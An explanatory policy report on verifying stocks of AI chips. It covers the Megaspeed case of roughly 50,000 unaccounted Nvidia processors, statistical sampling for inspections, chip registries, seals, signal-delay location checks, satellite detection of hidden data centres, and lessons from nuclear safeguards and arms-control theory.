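The best-known attempt to balance the books on a large stock of AI chips concerns Megaspeed, a Singapore company that puts Nvidia hardware in Southeast Asian data centres and rents it to customers including Alibaba. Grunewald (2026), in *What’s going on with Jensen Huang, Megaspeed, and export controls?*, sets out the figures, which Bloomberg gathered. Megaspeed started in 2023, so its opening stock was zero. By November 2025 it had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, worth at least $4.6 billion. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000. Nobody has published a list of chips that Megaspeed sold or returned, so the sum has to assume that there were none:

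(0 + 136,000 − 0) − 86,000 = 50,000

That is 37 percent of the imports. Epoch AI estimates the missing chips at about 111,000 H100e, because most of them seem to be from Nvidia's newer Blackwell generation. Its model allows for the possibility that none of them reached China.

The receipts come from Malaysian and Indonesian customs records, according to Crypto News Navigator's summary of the Bloomberg report, so a server that entered Malaysia and later moved to Indonesia could appear twice. In the physical count, Nvidia catalogued servers and racks that Bloomberg described as "equivalent to some 86,000 GPUs". Nvidia presumably counted the machines and multiplied by the number of GPUs in each.

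That multiplication can go wrong if an inspector mistakes one type of system for another. Internal Megaspeed records include a $1.52 billion order for 440 systems and a $2.12 billion deposit for 615 systems, according to Head Topics' *Megaspeed Recorded 13.3 Billion Dollars in Nvidia AI Hardware Contracts*, a copy of a Reuters report. Both come to about $3.45 million a system, which suggests racks of 72 chips rather than servers of eight. An inspector who took one of these racks for an ordinary server would miss 64 chips. A gap of 50,000 chips would take nearly 800 such mistakes, so miscounting is unlikely to explain most of it.

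| Possible explanation | Evidence that would settle it |
|---|---|
| The chips were in warehouses that Nvidia had not visited | Warehouse leases and a second count |
| The chips arrived after Nvidia's visits | The date of each visit and each customs entry |
| Customs records counted some chips twice | Serial numbers on the Malaysian and Indonesian entries |
| Nvidia misjudged the number of chips in each machine | The model number of every machine |
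| Megaspeed lawfully sold, returned or re-exported them | Sales contracts, return slips and export permits |
| Someone smuggled them into China | Serial numbers of hardware found in China |

The strongest innocent explanation for chips that seem to be missing is that they are in warehouses. A letter published by Senator Cotton's office describes a Malaysian data centre where US officials found controlled chips still in their boxes. Nvidia later said that it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, and its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said the company had "counted every one". If these statements are accurate, few or no chips were missing.

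Nvidia's count of Megaspeed's chips is open to doubt. Nvidia has not said how many chips it found in the warehouses. It told US officials that it had visited eight data centre operators, but two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Nvidia also has a commercial interest in the result, because the chips are its own products. At a Senate hearing on 3 December 2026, Senator Elizabeth Warren cited reports of Megaspeed's chips in Shanghai and said that Huang had lied about the count "unless he counted with his eyes closed" (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

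Lawful re-export from Malaysia is unlikely to explain much of the gap, at least for shipments in the second half of 2025. Malaysia has required a permit to export advanced American AI chips since July 2025. Its trade ministry has never given one to Speedmatrix, Megaspeed's Malaysian subsidiary, according to Știrile ProTV's *Malaezia anchetează o filială Megaspeed, client Nvidia, suspectată de deturnarea cipurilor AI*, a Romanian report. The ministry and Malaysian customs are checking whether any of Speedmatrix's chips left the country.

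The receipts also kept growing. Nvidia put Megaspeed on its "no sell" list in June 2025, but large shipments reached Speedmatrix for another eight months, according to a New York Times report repeated by *Tom's Hardware* in *US government confirms criminal investigation into Singapore company*. Nvidia says it had the Commerce Department's permission. *Megaspeed imported $787m of Nvidia chips after the 2025 ban* (Stanciuc, 2026) cites Bloomberg's figure of $787 million for the later imports. At Megaspeed's earlier average of about $34,000 a chip, that would buy some 23,000 chips, though some may already be included in the 136,000. Any new count would have to start from an updated import total.

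Before visiting any site, an auditor can check whether a holder's sites have enough power to run the chips it declares. At the 1,472 watts per chip that CoreWeave averaged for new equipment, 136,000 chips need 200 megawatts. One of Megaspeed's Malaysian hosts, the Bain Capital company BDC, had reserved 68.4 megawatts for it, enough for about 46,000 chips. By February 2026 BDC had given all of that capacity to another cloud company, Zenlayer, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Bain Capital's data centre unit cuts ties with Nvidia buyer* (2026). Any Megaspeed chips at the site must have moved, changed hands, or lost their reserved power, so a 2025 count of the site is out of date.

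The American investigation began in 2024. Hindustan Times' *New US investigation report reveals Nvidia placed Megaspeed on its 'no sell'* says that export control agents visited Megaspeed with Singaporean police in 2025 and interviewed Alice Huang, its chief executive at the time. In November 2026 the Justice and Commerce Departments confirmed a criminal investigation, but said only that criminal conduct "may have occurred". On 23 November Washington blacklisted Megaspeed and Apex, a Singapore subsidiary of Alibaba. Singapore is also investigating. Megaspeed denies smuggling, and the internal records that Reuters saw do not show hardware reaching China. *Jensen Huang hearing* (Mollman and Feldman, 2026) reports that Jensen Huang told senators he believed people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips. In his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), he said he had not believed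 that Megaspeed was doing so. The number of Megaspeed's chips in China could still be zero, or more than 50,000.

### How many servers to check

An inspector with a complete list of serial numbers does not have to find every server on it. She can pick some at random and ask to see those. If a share *p* of the listed servers is missing, the chance that *n* random checks turn up at least one missing server is

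1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If 5 percent of the servers are missing, each check has a 95 percent chance of finding the server in its place. The chance that 59 checks all do so is 0.95 to the power of 59, which is just under 5 percent. So 59 checks give a 95 percent chance of finding at least one missing server.

| Share of servers missing | Checks for a 95% chance of finding a gap | Checks for a 99% chance |
|---|---|---|
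| 37% (Megaspeed's apparent gap) | 7 | 11 |
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |

The number of servers an auditor needs to check hardly depends on the size of the stock. Checking 59 works about as well for a stock of 100,000 servers as for one of 5,000, and a very small stock needs slightly fewer. If it takes five minutes to find a server and read its label, one person can check 299 servers in about 25 hours. Megaspeed's 136,000 chips would fill 17,000 eight-chip servers, and checking them all would take one person about 1,400 hours.

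Sampling can also estimate the size of a gap. If 110 of the 299 sampled servers were missing, the inspector could be 95 percent confident that the true share missing was between about 31 and 42 percent. For Megaspeed, that would mean between 43,000 and 57,000 missing chips.

These odds hold only if the inspector draws the sample herself from the list of declared servers. If she picks servers from the racks instead, she cannot detect missing ones, because only servers that are present can be picked. The holder should also have no time to bring in servers from elsewhere after seeing which ones she has picked.

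A sample of sites is much weaker than a sample of servers. Suppose a company has 50 sites and all the missing servers belong at one of them. An inspector who visits ten sites at random has only a 20 percent chance of going to the right one, however carefully she counts. To get the odds in the table, she has to draw serial numbers from the whole list and visit the sites where those servers are listed. The company could reduce the travel by showing her some servers over live video, but then she has to trust the video.

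After 299 successful checks, the inspector can be 95 percent confident that less than 1 percent of the servers are missing. That would be good enough for most companies, but American companies together owned roughly 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, and 1 percent of that is 150,000 H100e, most of the capacity of the early Colossus cluster. The IAEA first decides how much plutonium matters, then chooses a sample large enough to detect the loss of that amount. If an agreement set the amount for AI chips at 10,000 out of 15 million, inspectors would need to check about 4,500 chips for the same confidence.

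The inspector also has to look inside some of the servers, because a server in the right place with the right label may have no accelerators in it. Smugglers have removed accelerators from servers after an inspection, according to Tom's Hardware's *Former Chinese gaming company with China govt ties accused of smuggling*. If a server is running, its management software can list the chips inside. Otherwise someone has to open it.

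### Serial numbers and custody records

Auditors need a list of chips to sample from, ideally one that the holder did not write alone. A chip registry would provide this by recording each chip's serial number, owner and location, and requiring owners to report any transfer. In 2026, no government had such a registry covering all the chips in its country, though manufacturers and sellers have some of this information in their own files.

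Reporters traced a server rack in Shanghai using a serial number from loan documents. A Chinese firm had pledged the rack as security for a loan of 96 million yuan. A public warranty database showed that the Taiwanese company Gigabyte had made the rack and that its model matched Nvidia's GB300 NVL72, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia Blackwell tech used at China site tied to Alice Huang*. Shipping that model to China without a US licence is illegal. Gigabyte at first refused to say who had bought the rack, but later confirmed that the servers had originally gone to a customer in Malaysia, without naming it, as Lowyat.NET reports in *NVIDIA Expands Export Control Measures With Hardware Tracking For Non-US Neocloud Providers*.

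The public could trace the rack no further, but an investigator with a subpoena could ask Gigabyte for the name and check whether the serial number was on the list of hardware Nvidia says it counted at Megaspeed. If it was, Nvidia's count was wrong or the rack left afterwards. If not, the rack probably came from another buyer, or from a Megaspeed shipment the count missed. The data centre has ties to Megaspeed's former chief executive, but that doesn't show that Megaspeed ever owned the rack.

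Custody records would make this routine. At each handover, from chip factory to server maker to distributor to data centre, seller and buyer would each record the serial numbers. An auditor would compare the two records and look for chips that one party shipped and the other never received. Nuclear accountants make the same comparison whenever material moves between plants. The method would work for Megaspeed, whose hardware reportedly came from only two suppliers, Nvidia and the server maker Aivres, according to Epoch AI. Their sales ledgers could replace the customs estimate of 136,000.

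Tom's Hardware points out that Nvidia sells mostly through distributors and other intermediaries, and that individual chips become much harder to trace once they are inside a server. A useful registry would therefore have to link each chip's serial number to its server's, and repair staff would have to update the registry whenever they replaced a failed chip.

Some purchase records don't name the chips that were bought. C4ADS (2026), an American non-profit that investigates illicit trade, found at least 56 restricted Nvidia chips in the purchases of Chinese universities and research institutes between July 2025 and January 2026. Sellers had bundled them into contracts worth millions of dollars. C4ADS counted only chips that the documents mentioned by name, so its total is a minimum. A registry compiled from old purchase records would also miss unnamed chips.

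A registry records who last reported having a chip. To confirm that they still have it, someone has to look at the chip or get a reliable signal from it.

### Inspections, cameras and seals

Limited inspections already happen. American agents carry out end-use checks abroad, and Nvidia made several spot checks at Megaspeed's sites in 2025. In one smuggling case listed by Epoch AI, a $120 million order was so large that Nvidia staff had to inspect the hardware in person to confirm that the customer had installed it properly. Epoch still counts the order's 2,400 chips as diverted.

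A visit can confirm a declared stock only for the day it takes place. Tom's Hardware mentions an accusation that DeepSeek set up "ghost" data centres in Southeast Asia to pass audits, then shipped the processors onward. A later surprise visit would probably have exposed such a scheme. Cameras are another option. Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, propose that international inspectors count the chips in a data centre and then install cameras, mainly to make sure the declared chips stay there.

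Sealing stored chips would be cheaper than testing them again at every visit. Nuclear inspectors put numbered seals on containers that nobody needs to open, and on later visits they check the seals instead of measuring the contents again. An inspector checking a government's chip reserve could similarly open a random sample of crates, plug in some of the chips to confirm that they work and are the declared model, then seal all the crates. Sealing suits a warehouse better than a working data centre, where technicians have to open servers for repairs.

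Scher and Thiergart think that inspections could start immediately because they need no new technology. But a data centre operator would have to let foreign inspectors into rooms that contain its customers' machines, and a defence ministry would probably refuse. Counting serial numbers reveals less than examining what the chips are doing, but it still reveals how much hardware the owner has and where it is.

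### Location from signal delay

Auditors can also check roughly where a chip is without visiting it. A server at a known place sends the chip a message, the chip signs its reply with a secret key stored inside it, and the server measures how long the reply takes. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond. If a server in Singapore gets the reply within 2 milliseconds, the chip is at most 200 kilometres away, because the signal has to travel there and back. That is consistent with the chip being in Johor. A reply from Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres away, would take at least 38 milliseconds.

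The test can prove that a chip is near but not that it is far away. A chip in Johor might also take 38 milliseconds to reply if the network is slow or the signal takes an indirect route. An auditor would therefore need to repeat the measurement from servers in several places, and should treat a slow reply as a reason to visit, not as proof of smuggling.

A cheat cannot make signals travel faster than light, but might steal a chip's key. A cheap computer in Johor could then answer for a chip in Shanghai. Scher and Thiergart regard this as the main security problem and expect the method to need chips that resist tampering better than today's. They suggest building the method into new chips or adding a second processor alongside existing ones. The method suits secretive owners because inspectors don't have to enter the building and learn only the chip's general location.

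A signal-delay test doesn't work on a chip without power. Chips stored in a warehouse would fail it even if none were missing, unless their keeper periodically plugged them in and connected them to a network.

#### Nvidia's programme of 30 November

The closest tool in use is Fleet Intelligence, tracking software that Nvidia introduced in 2025 and is now making compulsory for "neoclouds" (specialist cloud companies) outside the United States. Nvidia did not say in its announcement how precise the software is. The company also said it would keep checking customers' sites after delivery.

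Fleet Intelligence covered more than 100,000 data centre processors at the time. Even if all of them were B300s, they would amount to 250,000 H100e, a little over 1 percent of the world's stock at the end of 2025. Nvidia expects the number to grow. But the requirement leaves out neoclouds in the United States and companies that buy chips for their own use, and Nvidia has not disclosed how it will enforce the rule or penalise companies that ignore it, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*.

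The programme might have helped with Megaspeed, which fits the description of a neocloud. If its 136,000 processors had been set up to report, Nvidia could have listed the ones that had not reported instead of searching buildings. Chips still in their boxes would not have reported either, so inspectors would still have had to visit the warehouses, but they would have known which serial numbers to look for.

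Lowyat.NET reports that Malaysia's trade minister, Johari Abdul Ghani, has urged Nvidia to be more open about which companies buy its processors. Malaysia could use that information to check for unauthorised re-exports, but Nvidia's new tool and the tracking that the Chip Security Act would require are both meant for American officials.

| Method | What it proves | Main cost | Status in late 2026 |
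|---|---|---|---|
| Random checks on site | Most of the listed chips were there on that day | Inspectors' time, travel and access to private sites | American officials and Nvidia do some, but there are no international inspections |
| Chip registry | Who last reported having each chip | Every owner must report every transfer and repair | No national registry, only companies' own files |
| Custody records | Each seller's and buyer's account of a handover | Companies must share customer names | Companies have them, and investigators can demand them |
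| Cameras and seals | Chips have probably not left since the last visit | Equipment and return visits | Routine for nuclear material, proposed for AI chips |
| Signal delay | A chip with power and a secure key is within a certain distance | Software, reference servers and tamper-resistant keys | Proposed for treaties, while Nvidia's software reports locations to help audits |

### Proposals for an international count

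The two most detailed of these proposals come from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American non-profit that considers advanced AI a threat to human survival. They share an author, Aaron Scher, so their agreement is not independent support for the method.

Scher and Thiergart describe a two-stage count. First, either each country reports its chips and inspectors visit to confirm the report, or inspectors monitor the factories and record chips as they come off the line. Cameras or location checks then keep the chips under observation. The plan concentrates on chips rather than buildings because a few companies make nearly all the chips, and because many scattered data centres can work together on one task.

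Scher and Thiergart assume that the cheater is a government with plenty of money and skilled engineers. Nvidia's software addresses smugglers and careless customers, a much easier problem. A state that wanted to deceive foreign inspectors would have physical possession of its chips and could try to extract their keys, so Scher and Thiergart think that giving inspectors physical access can often make up for technology that isn't ready. They also propose interviews and whistleblower protection, which could expose a false list that was consistent on paper.

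The later plan, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025), is a draft treaty to halt the development of AI far more capable than people. The United States and China would lead a coalition that located existing chips, tracked new ones from the factory and moved them into monitored sites. Each of the two countries could also verify the other's compliance through its own efforts. Nobody could keep more than 16 H100e together outside the monitored sites. That many cost about $500,000 in 2025.

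That limit would make an inspector's work easier. Today, if she finds a room full of AI chips, she has to work out who owns them and whether they are on someone's list. Under the treaty, any large group of chips outside a monitored site would break the rules, whoever owned it. She would compare the ledger with the chips at a limited number of known sites. Finding hidden sites would still be a separate task, for which the draft relies on intelligence agencies, electricity records, whistleblowers and short-notice inspections.

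The rule would also affect many people who are not building advanced AI. Two eight-chip H100 servers would be legal at exactly 16 H100e, but a single eight-chip B200 server would exceed the limit at 18. A university laboratory with one such server would have to move it to a monitored site and use it over a network, or replace it with something slower. The limit would allow fewer chips with each new generation unless the parties raised it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that the treaty would impose costs on industry and could leak sensitive information, and that governments do not yet have the political will to adopt it.

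A reserve would be easier to bring under this rule than a working data centre. A government that already stores its emergency chips in one or two buildings could let inspectors seal them there without moving them or interrupting anyone's work.

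## Looking for undeclared chips

If an inspector draws 299 serial numbers from a government's list and finds every one of those servers, she has good evidence that the list is correct. But because her sample came from the list, she has learned nothing about chips the government left off it. To test whether the list is complete, she has to search places that nobody has declared. She can't calculate her odds of finding undeclared chips, since she doesn't know how many such places there are or whether any of them holds chips. If she finds nothing, the list may be complete, or she may have searched the wrong places.

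Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, treat the search for undeclared clusters as a separate task from checking declared ones. They point out that a government planning to cheat will do so where inspectors are least likely to notice, so the audit is only as strong as its weakest task. If inspectors have a 95 percent chance of noticing that servers are missing from declared sites but only a 20 percent chance of finding an undeclared data centre, a government that wants to hide chips will use the undeclared site, and the audit will have a 20 percent chance of catching it. Checking more serial numbers would not improve those odds. Baker and colleagues acknowledge one exception, that a government could spread a violation in small parts over declared and undeclared sites.

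### Iraq and South Africa

Before 1991, IAEA inspectors checked a state's declared nuclear material at the facilities where the state said it was. Iraq met that standard. After the Gulf War, inspectors returned to its Tuwaitha research centre and found that none of the highly enriched uranium for its two reactors seemed to be missing or to have gone into weapons. The weapons programme used other material at other sites. During the second round of inspections, Iraq blocked access to an undeclared site where it was trying to hide a large part of its uranium enrichment effort.

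Inspectors got that far only because Iraq had lost a war, and the ceasefire terms gave a special IAEA Action Team much wider powers than ordinary inspectors had. Veterans of both kinds of inspection discuss the difference in *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a video series from PNNL, an American government laboratory. Routine inspections did not uncover the weapons programmes of South Africa or Libya either, which the two governments disclosed themselves.

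The IAEA's member states responded by widening its task. According to the Arms Control Association's *The IAEA’s State-Level Concept and the Law of Unintended Consequences*, decisions between 1991 and 1993 reaffirmed the agency's right and duty to check for undeclared as well as declared material. By the end of the decade, the IAEA defined its safeguards as verifying that states' declarations were both correct and complete.

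South Africa was an early test. It signed an inspection agreement in September 1991. One of the veterans recalls in the PNNL series that a group of states got the IAEA's General Conference to pass a resolution that autumn asking for assurance about the country's inventory. In 1993 the government announced that it had built six nuclear weapons and dismantled them. Inspectors then had to establish that it had declared all its weapons material, some of it more than a decade old.

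The inspectors checked South Africa's declaration by reconstructing its production history. An enrichment plant separates natural uranium into a small stream rich in uranium-235, the isotope bombs need, and a large stream of waste that is poor in it. All the uranium-235 that goes in must come out in one stream or the other. A hundred tonnes of natural uranium contain about 711 kilograms of it, so if the waste contains 500 kilograms, the products must contain the other 211, whatever the owner has declared. The inspectors worked through the South African plant's operating records and concluded that the declared amount was consistent with what the plant could have made. South Africa also invited them to every site connected with the old programme, according to *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament* (2023), a study from the Swedish peace research institute SIPRI.

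A chip auditor could search for undeclared sites, as inspectors did in Iraq, or work out from production records how many chips should exist and ask where they all are.

### Can outsiders find a hidden data centre?

Koopmanschap and Barten (2026), in *How to Catch a GPU*, a July paper from the Existential Risk Observatory, a Dutch non-profit, examined how small a data centre can be before outsiders stop being able to find it. Their starting principle is that any group of chips large enough to break an AI agreement has to be under monitoring. They divide the work into three sub-problems:

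- preventing escape, which means making sure that monitored chips do not break the agreement
- preventing uncontrolled acquisition, which means making sure that new chips go into monitored sites
- detecting hidden capacity, which means finding existing chips that are outside monitoring

Koopmanschap and Barten then sorted the measures in eight published proposals under these headings. They found 15 kinds of measure for preventing escape, from cameras to kill switches, 11 for uncontrolled acquisition, and only eight for hidden capacity. Two of the proposals contain no measure for finding hidden chips. Yet Koopmanschap and Barten expect detection to fail first as the size of a forbidden cluster shrinks. Inspectors can watch known chips one by one, however few there are, and can cut the power as a last resort, but they can't do either to chips they haven't found.

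#### Chips without a known owner

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's ownership data to estimate how much compute could be hidden. Epoch had assigned 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million "chips" to named companies. The remaining 4.5 million consisted of 1.12 million attributed to Chinese buyers as a group and 3.36 million belonging to everyone else. Koopmanschap and Barten think further work could trace all but roughly a million of these, and they treat that million as a rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

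The world total of 20.2 million is in H100 equivalents (H100e), although Koopmanschap and Barten call the units chips. Epoch AI says that Google's 5 million H100e are about 25 percent of the world total and that Chinese companies own just over 5 percent. Both shares match a total of 20.2 million only if that total is also in H100e. The difference matters when looking for the hardware, because a million H100e could be 400,000 B300s or more than 3 million A100s.

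The limit of a million is also less certain than it appears. Double counting that Epoch AI corrected in April 2026 had inflated the figure for other owners by about a million H100e, as much as the whole limit. Epoch's method also leaves out unsold inventory, which probably includes most of the H200s stored in Hong Kong. Most importantly, Epoch can know who owns a chip without knowing where it is. If a government asked a domestic cloud company to leave one of its buildings off a declaration, the chips inside would be among the 15.7 million that Epoch had traced. The limit is therefore better evidence of how many chips smugglers might hold than of how many a government might hide.

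#### Where detection weakens

Outsiders can find most data centres of about 10,000 H100e, which draw roughly 10 megawatts, if nobody is trying to hide them. Smaller ones are much harder to detect because large cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and below that size data centres use the same cooling equipment as their neighbours. A 10-megawatt data centre fits into about 2,000 square metres, and a row of cooling towers beside such a small building stands out. In the United States, 43 percent of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3 percent of smaller ones.

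| Size of site | Power | Cooling seen from above | Who else uses that much electricity all day |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers, unusual for so small a building | An estimated 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide, plus cryptocurrency mines, smelters and paper mills |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers like those of hospitals, hotels and supermarkets | Somewhere between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres, plus large hospitals and cold stores |
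| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Packaged air conditioning, which 43 percent of US commercial buildings have | 10,000 to 30,000 data centres, plus a share of the millions of mid-size American businesses |

Electricity records can narrow the search but cannot identify a data centre on their own. Data centres, unlike offices, draw nearly constant power day and night, but so do paper mills. Only the utility has the records, so a foreign auditor would need its cooperation. It is still worth checking both a building's appearance and its electricity use, because either may be unusual when the other is not.

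The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. It comes largely from a program that the researcher Joshua Clymer published in 2025 to recognise data centres in satellite images. The program recognised every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed every one below, but the sample included only four smaller ones, at 0.5, 0.5, 1.2 and 3.2 megawatts. Even a program that recognised half of all small data centres would miss four in a row about 6 percent of the time. The sample had none between 3.2 and 10 megawatts, so detection could begin to fail anywhere in that range. Koopmanschap and Barten caution that their number is based on a single open analysis. That analysis shows that detection is possible at 10,000 H100e but does not rule it out at smaller sizes, where a more determined search or an intelligence agency might do better.

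The Federation of American Scientists is more pessimistic. Its study of satellite imagery focuses on sites of at least 50 to 100 megawatts, and it warns that analysts may miss even those unless they already know where to look, because the buildings can look too generic. It describes automated detection as still mostly conceptual. The disagreement may come partly from the difference between sorting a sample of images and searching a whole country. If a country has 100,000 large buildings and a program wrongly flags one in a hundred, analysts must investigate about a thousand false leads in each search to find a handful of real sites.

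Cost is a smaller obstacle, at least for governments. Commercial images start at about $15 per square kilometre, according to the Federation, so imaging all of Malaysia once would cost around $5 million, and all of China around $145 million. Sharper images cost many times more. Heat-sensing satellites might also help. A commercial satellite launched in March 2026 can distinguish features 3.5 metres across, which should be enough to see that a roof or a row of chillers is warmer than its surroundings.

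Koopmanschap and Barten say that outsiders cannot rule out deliberately hidden facilities of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, although hiding one of the larger size would be difficult. They stress that this range is uncertain.

The limit is more reliably stated in megawatts than in chips, because satellite images show cooling equipment, not the chips themselves. By Epoch's rule that a site needs about twice the rated power of its chips, 10 megawatts would run about 7,000 H100s, or 5,000 B200s with the computing power of 11,400 H100s. As chips become more efficient, a site too small to notice will hold more compute. The limit applies only to chips that are running, because any number of chips can be stored in a warehouse without cooling towers.

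### Agreements that start at 16 chips

Four of the eight proposals set numerical limits, and most of the hardware limits are well below 10,000 H100e. The lowest is in the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues, which requires monitoring for any group of more than 16 H100s. *A Narrow Path*, by Andrea Miotti and colleagues, and *Keep the Future Human*, by Anthony Aguirre, would require licences for clusters above a certain speed and ban those above a higher one. Ananthi Al Ramiah and colleagues limit only the size of a training run, measured by the total number of operations used to make a model.

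The last column of the table shows how long a site of 10,000 H100s, about the smallest that satellites can find, would need for the largest run each draft allows. At 16-bit precision, 10,000 H100s can perform about 10¹⁹ operations a second, so a run of 10²⁴ operations takes about 28 hours. Real training reaches only part of a chip's peak speed, so actual times would probably be two or three times as long.

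| Draft | Oversight begins at | Clusters banned above | Training runs banned above | Time for 10,000 H100s at full speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scher and colleagues | 16 H100s | No figure | 10²⁴ operations | 28 hours |
| Al Ramiah and colleagues | No figure | No figure | 10²⁵ operations | 12 days |
| Miotti and colleagues | About 100 H100s | About 10,000 H100s | 10²⁷ operations | 3 years |
| Aguirre | About 1,000 H100s | About 100,000 H100s | 10²⁷ operations | 3 years |

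The same arithmetic explains why Scher and colleagues chose such a low number. Sixteen H100s running at full speed for a year would perform about 5 × 10²³ operations, half the level at which the draft bans a training run and 50 times the level at which it starts monitoring one. But Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to reliably find only clusters of about 10,000 H100s or more, which are at least 625 times larger. Between those two sizes, the treaty would depend on informants, sales records and inspectors. Satellites are much better suited to enforcing the two drafts' bans on very large clusters. Aguirre's ban applies at about 100,000 H100s, ten times the detection limit.

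Missing a few small sites can be acceptable when estimating a national total, but not when verifying a treaty. American companies owned roughly 15 million H100e at the end of 2025, so an auditor would have to miss 15 sites of 10,000 H100e each to undercount that total by 1 percent. In a country with 50,000 H100e, missing five sites of 2,000 each would leave out a fifth of the stock. Estimates from satellite surveys are therefore least reliable for countries with small holdings, which is most countries.

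Epoch AI warned that there were many data centres below 100 megawatts, which together could hold a significant amount of compute, according to 404 Media's *Researchers Are Hunting America for Hidden Datacenters*. Clymer's program started to fail at a tenth of that size, 10 megawatts. Epoch finds its candidates through news reports, rumours and existing databases, so this search can miss a 50-megawatt site that never made the news, even if its cooling towers are plainly visible.

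### Starting from the factory

The alternative is the South African method, in which an auditor works out how many chips the factories have made and traces them to their owners. Scher and Thiergart take this approach in their plan for an international count. One reason, given in MIRI's March 2026 *Summary* of their report, is that many data centres do not train AI, so searching for data centres would waste effort on the wrong buildings.

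Chipmaking is also easier to watch than data centres because few firms do it. Besides TSMC and the three big memory makers, an auditor would need to follow only a few other companies, such as the Dutch firm ASML, the sole maker of the lithography machines that print the finest circuits. Koopmanschap and Barten describe a system in which inspectors would follow each new chip from fabrication through testing and packaging to a monitored site. Governments would by default refuse any transfer outside the system and halt production at any factory that inspectors could not track. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a secret factory for leading AI chips infeasible for now because such plants are too large and complex.

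Because the suppliers are separate, an auditor could check one's records against another's. An H200 has about 141 gigabytes of HBM, so 10,000 of them need about 1.4 million gigabytes. If a packaging plant reported 8,000 H200s but had received memory for 10,000, it would have to account for the rest, much as a uranium plant has to account for its uranium-235. This is also one of the few ways to count chips in storage, since production records include chips that have never been switched on.

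Factory records are much less useful for chips that have already left the factory. Some 20 million H100e had done so by the end of 2025, and no inspector tracked them. Auditors would have to trace these chips through sales ledgers, which often don't show where a chip went after its first sale. Auditors would therefore still have to search for the old chips, although Koopmanschap and Barten point out that one search, when an agreement begins, would be enough if every later chip went into a monitored site.

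Untracked older chips would matter less over time if production kept growing. At the pace of the year to mid-2026, chips made before the count began would supply about 6 percent of the world's compute after three years. But the draft treaty by Scher and colleagues and the proposal by Al Ramiah and colleagues would both cap chip production. Under a strict cap, the untracked chips would remain a large part of the total until they wore out.

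Most of the relevant factories are in countries that cooperate with the United States, but those that make Huawei's chips in China are not. A count that started from TSMC and the big memory makers would be least complete for China, the country American officials most want to measure. Chinese officials would have the same problem measuring American chips if Washington did not share its records.

### Why a government might refuse inspectors

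Search from outside has limits, so a rival that wants assurance will ask to look inside. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) argues that states often refuse because inspectors learn more than whether a state is complying. An inspector who confirms that a military base has no forbidden weapons also learns the layout of the base, which would help her government attack it. This helps explain why two states continue an expensive arms race when both would be better off agreeing to stop. The paper finds the usual explanation, fear of secret cheating, insufficient because a state could prove its compliance by opening its territory to the other side.

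Their model has a state that may arm in secret and another that monitors it. In slightly simplified notation, the two can make a deal without inspections only if

δ[λ + τ(1 − λ)]S ≥ δλG − k

The right side is the temptation to cheat: the chance λ that a period of secret arming succeeds, times the gain G from being newly armed, minus the cost k of trying. The left side is what the cheater stands to lose. S is what the two states save by avoiding an arms race or war, and it is the most that the monitoring state can offer as a reward for compliance. The cheater loses S if it succeeds, because new weapons soon become known, or if foreign intelligence detects the attempt, which happens with probability τ. The factor δ reduces the weight of later periods.

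With invented values of 0.95 for δ, 0.1 for λ, 4 for S, 14 for G and 0.2 for k, the deal holds only if τ is at least about 22 percent. If satellites and spies would detect cheating only 10 percent of the time, the deal fails unless the monitored state admits inspectors. Inspectors raise τ, but what they learn can also improve their own side's prospects in a conflict. If it improves them enough, the monitoring state would do better to break the deal and use the advantage. In some situations, therefore, any inspections thorough enough to reassure the monitoring state would reveal too much for the monitored state to be safe.

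Coe and Vaynman test this on three periods that account for almost 40 percent of the world's arming in the past two centuries. One is Iraq again, after inspectors had exposed its programme. They argue that Iraq obstructed the most intrusive inspections because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein, not because it still had weapons to hide. The obstruction kept inspectors from giving full assurance, which contributed to the war of 2003. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections for fear of revealing its military weaknesses, while France insisted on them because it could not otherwise be sure that Germany remained weaker. The most successful agreement of that period limited large warships, which each side could count through ordinary espionage. During the Cold War, too, most agreements covered weapons that each superpower could monitor alone.

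A rival can already see a 100-megawatt data centre from space, so its owner gives little away by confirming that it exists. An agreement covering only sites of that size would need few inspectors, but a limit of 16 chips would need a great many, in universities, hospitals, company server rooms and barracks. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) describes a general problem with dual-use technology, which is that states want to limit military competition without giving up valuable civilian uses. AI chips have this problem too. An army and a bank can use the same model of chip, so a search for undeclared chips has to cover both.

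Baker and colleagues reply to this argument, at least for counting chips. Declaring which chips a company owns would be much less useful to anyone else than declaring how it uses them, which would reveal models and training methods that a competitor could copy. A declaration of ownership could help an enemy choose targets, but the United States and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear bases were despite the same danger. The precedent is imperfect, because both countries also had missile submarines whose positions they kept secret, and a state can't hide its data centres in the same way. Still, the locations of the largest sites are already public, so declaring them would add little to the risk.

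Checks can also be designed to reveal less to inspectors. Baker and colleagues propose secure computers, trusted by both sides, that would take in detailed records and release only a verdict, such as whether the declared and observed numbers match. These computers need more development before a state could rely on them against a capable opponent. Whistleblower programmes and staff interviews are ready now and expose no equipment, but they work only if someone who knows about the undeclared chips is willing to talk. A site with a thousand staff is more likely to have such a person than a storeroom with two.

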